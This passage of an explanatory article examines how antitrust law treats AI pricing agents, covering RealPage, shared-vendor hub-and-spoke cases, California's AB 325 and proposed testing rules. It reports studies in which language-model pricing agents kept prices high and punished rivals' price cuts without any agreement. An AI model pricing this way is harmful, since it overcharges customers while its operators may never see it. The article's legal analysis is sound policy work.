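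The assurance may be legally accurate, because an agent that only watches a rival's prices does not collaborate with anyone, but it doesn't rule out high prices. The merchant is safe because there was no agreement, not because of the assurance. The Sherman Act is a general intent crime, as Glad explains, so the government must prove that the conduct was intentional but not that the defendant knew it was illegal. Even a lawyer's approval is no defence, and a chatbot's is unlikely to be one either.

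### The same vendor, model or prompt

When competitors buy pricing software from the same supplier, lawyers describe the arrangement as a wheel. The supplier is the hub, its contracts with the firms are the spokes, and an agreement among the firms is the rim. Glad calls the rim the deciding element in these cases. If the firms have agreed among themselves, the arrangement is price-fixing among competitors, which is unlawful "per se", meaning a court need not study its effects on the market. Otherwise, a court judges each contract under the "rule of reason", weighing its harms against its benefits.

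US courts have reached different results on different facts. In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, a Seattle court held in 2024 that a claim of price-fixing through shared software could go ahead under the per se rule. Courts dismissed two cases about hotel software, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* and *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels themselves.

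The best-known case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. The government alleged that landlords agreed to share confidential data through the software and use it to align their prices (Department of Justice, *Competitive Impact Statement*, 2025). As evidence, it cited a saying about a rising tide and ships that RealPage and landlords allegedly used to explain how the software would move rents. Such a remark matters because it suggests that customers knew what they were joining.

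The settlement leaves the software on the market but restricts the data it can use. To recommend a rent, it may generally use only the landlord's own confidential data and public information. RealPage may train its models on other confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. RealPage must also let landlords reject a recommendation, and any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

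Users of the software have also faced consequences. The landlord LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment would have complied with the RealPage rule on recommendations, because they kept prices high without any confidential data from their rivals. One critic of the settlement told Common Dreams that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". That is true if the firms have agreed to fix them. Without an agreement, a ban on reading rivals' public prices would stop these agents, but it would also forbid a petrol station owner from checking the price across the street.

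Two firms that separately rent the same general-purpose model share a hub but have no obvious rim, meaning an agreement with each other. Glad says most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, so competitors could still turn the model into a hub for collusion by entering confidential data, knowing that it will shape each other's recommendations. A prosecutor would have to prove both the data flow and the understanding between the firms. A shared prompt template would prove neither, though a sales pitch promising that prices stay high when all customers use the template might help prove the understanding.

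California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, goes further than federal law by covering any "common pricing algorithm". According to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), this is an algorithm that has at least two users and draws on competitors' data. Bloomberg Law's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) reports that public data count too, while a firm using its own software is unaffected. A vendor's pricing agent that reads rivals' posted prices could therefore qualify.

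But a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion, so the law probably prohibits little that was previously legal, according to an analysis on Mondaq (2025). The more practical change may be procedural. Under the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis, a complaint need only make a conspiracy plausible, without including facts that tend to exclude independent action. More cases should then survive long enough for plaintiffs to demand the prompts and logs. Other states have acted more narrowly; New York's law, for example, deals with rental housing.

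### A firm that knows and keeps the agent

Suppose a manager learns that the agent's prices are well above the competitive level and leaves it running. Glad says that intent depends on "what you knew and what you did with what you knew", which seems to count against the manager, but intent is only one part of the offence. The petrol station owner also knows that $5.50 is a good price for both stations, and the law does not require either station to lower its price.

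A prosecutor would have to show that the manager kept the agent as part of an understanding with a rival. The original prompt would be little evidence of this, because the manager wrote it before learning how the agent would price. Later edits to the prompt might be better evidence, as would emails about why the firm kept the agent. The agent's notes are weak evidence even of why it chose its prices, let alone of what the manager had in mind.

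Doing nothing is legally riskier once someone has told all the firms what to expect. In the EU's *Eturas* case, the operator of a shared booking system announced a cap on discounts to the travel agencies that used it. According to an article on Mondaq, agencies that knew of the announcement could be liable unless they publicly distanced themselves from it or reported it. By the same reasoning, if a vendor tells customers that its pricing agents work best when nobody overrides them, every customer who stays silent could risk liability.

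Many firms will never reach this point because they will not know that their prices are too high. Fish and colleagues quote the economist Timo Klein, who warned in 2020 that self-taught collusion may be very hard to prosecute because firms may not know what strategy their algorithm has learned.

### Should the law change?

Glad argues that existing law is enough for the conduct it is meant to punish. He says "the model did it" is not compliance. Since November 2024, the Justice Department's guidance for judging compliance programmes has included questions about whether a firm assesses the antitrust risks of its AI and pricing software. In March 2026, the acting head of the European Commission's antitrust department also pointed to existing powers, saying that a broad review of pricing algorithms had found "red flags" and that current rules allowed investigations (Crofts, 2026, *Pricing algorithms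 throwing up 'red flags' in EU scrutiny, McCallum says*). The Commission's chief competition economist was less settled about agents that collude on their own initiative, saying the risk needed "serious reflections" (MLex, *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says*).

The present rule lets a firm know in advance what it must not do. Keeping it also avoids rewriting the law based on simulations, when nobody has yet measured collusion between language-model agents in a real market. But if such collusion does occur, the rule leaves customers with no remedy against firms that never coordinated.

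Joseph Harrington proposed a different rule in his 2018 article *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*. He argued that current law does not cover collusion by such agents, and that it should prohibit certain pricing algorithms without requiring proof of an agreement. The obvious candidates are algorithms that use reward-punishment strategies. Courts look for communication between human managers partly because they cannot observe the managers' strategies directly, but an investigator can examine a program or test how it responds.

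This works better for a Q-learning program, whose whole strategy is in a table, than for a language model, whose strategy is not written down anywhere. An investigator would have to force price cuts and see how the model responds, as Tran and Yu did. Their results suggest the rule might ban GPT-5.2, which punished price cuts but usually did not reach cartel-like prices, and allow Qwen3-8B, which overcharged without punishing price cuts. A rule against high prices themselves would cover Qwen3-8B, but a regulator would need to know the competitive price to apply it.

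Riemer and colleagues favour certification, under which a firm would be at fault for using an untested agent, whatever prices resulted and whether or not it had dealt with a rival. Jain and Kiran similarly propose simulations that try many wordings of the prompt before a firm uses it. They also want firms to disclose their prompts, and regulators to create safe harbours, conditions under which a firm that decides independently is protected from liability. Disclosure would have to be confidential, since rivals could infer from a published prompt how a firm's agent is likely to behave.

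A certificate could also divide responsibility sensibly, with the vendor answering for the version it tested and the firm for any changes. But results vary widely between runs of the same agent, so an agent that often prices like a cartel could pass a short test. Thorough tests cost money, which would burden small shops most.

The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) advises firms to consider stress-testing their prompts and adding explicit instructions against collusion, although such instructions have raised prices with at least one small model. In February 2026 the CMA opened a more conventional case, an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through a data tool owned by CoStar, with a first stage of information gathering scheduled to run until August (CMA, *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services*, 2026).

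The UK can also use a market investigation, which suits autonomous collusion better than prosecution does. The CMA may be able to remedy coordination this way without establishing that the firms reached any understanding, tacit or explicit, so it could act against high prices even if every merchant had behaved in good faith. It would still have to decide what to order the firms to do, and adding a sentence to their agents' prompts might not be enough.
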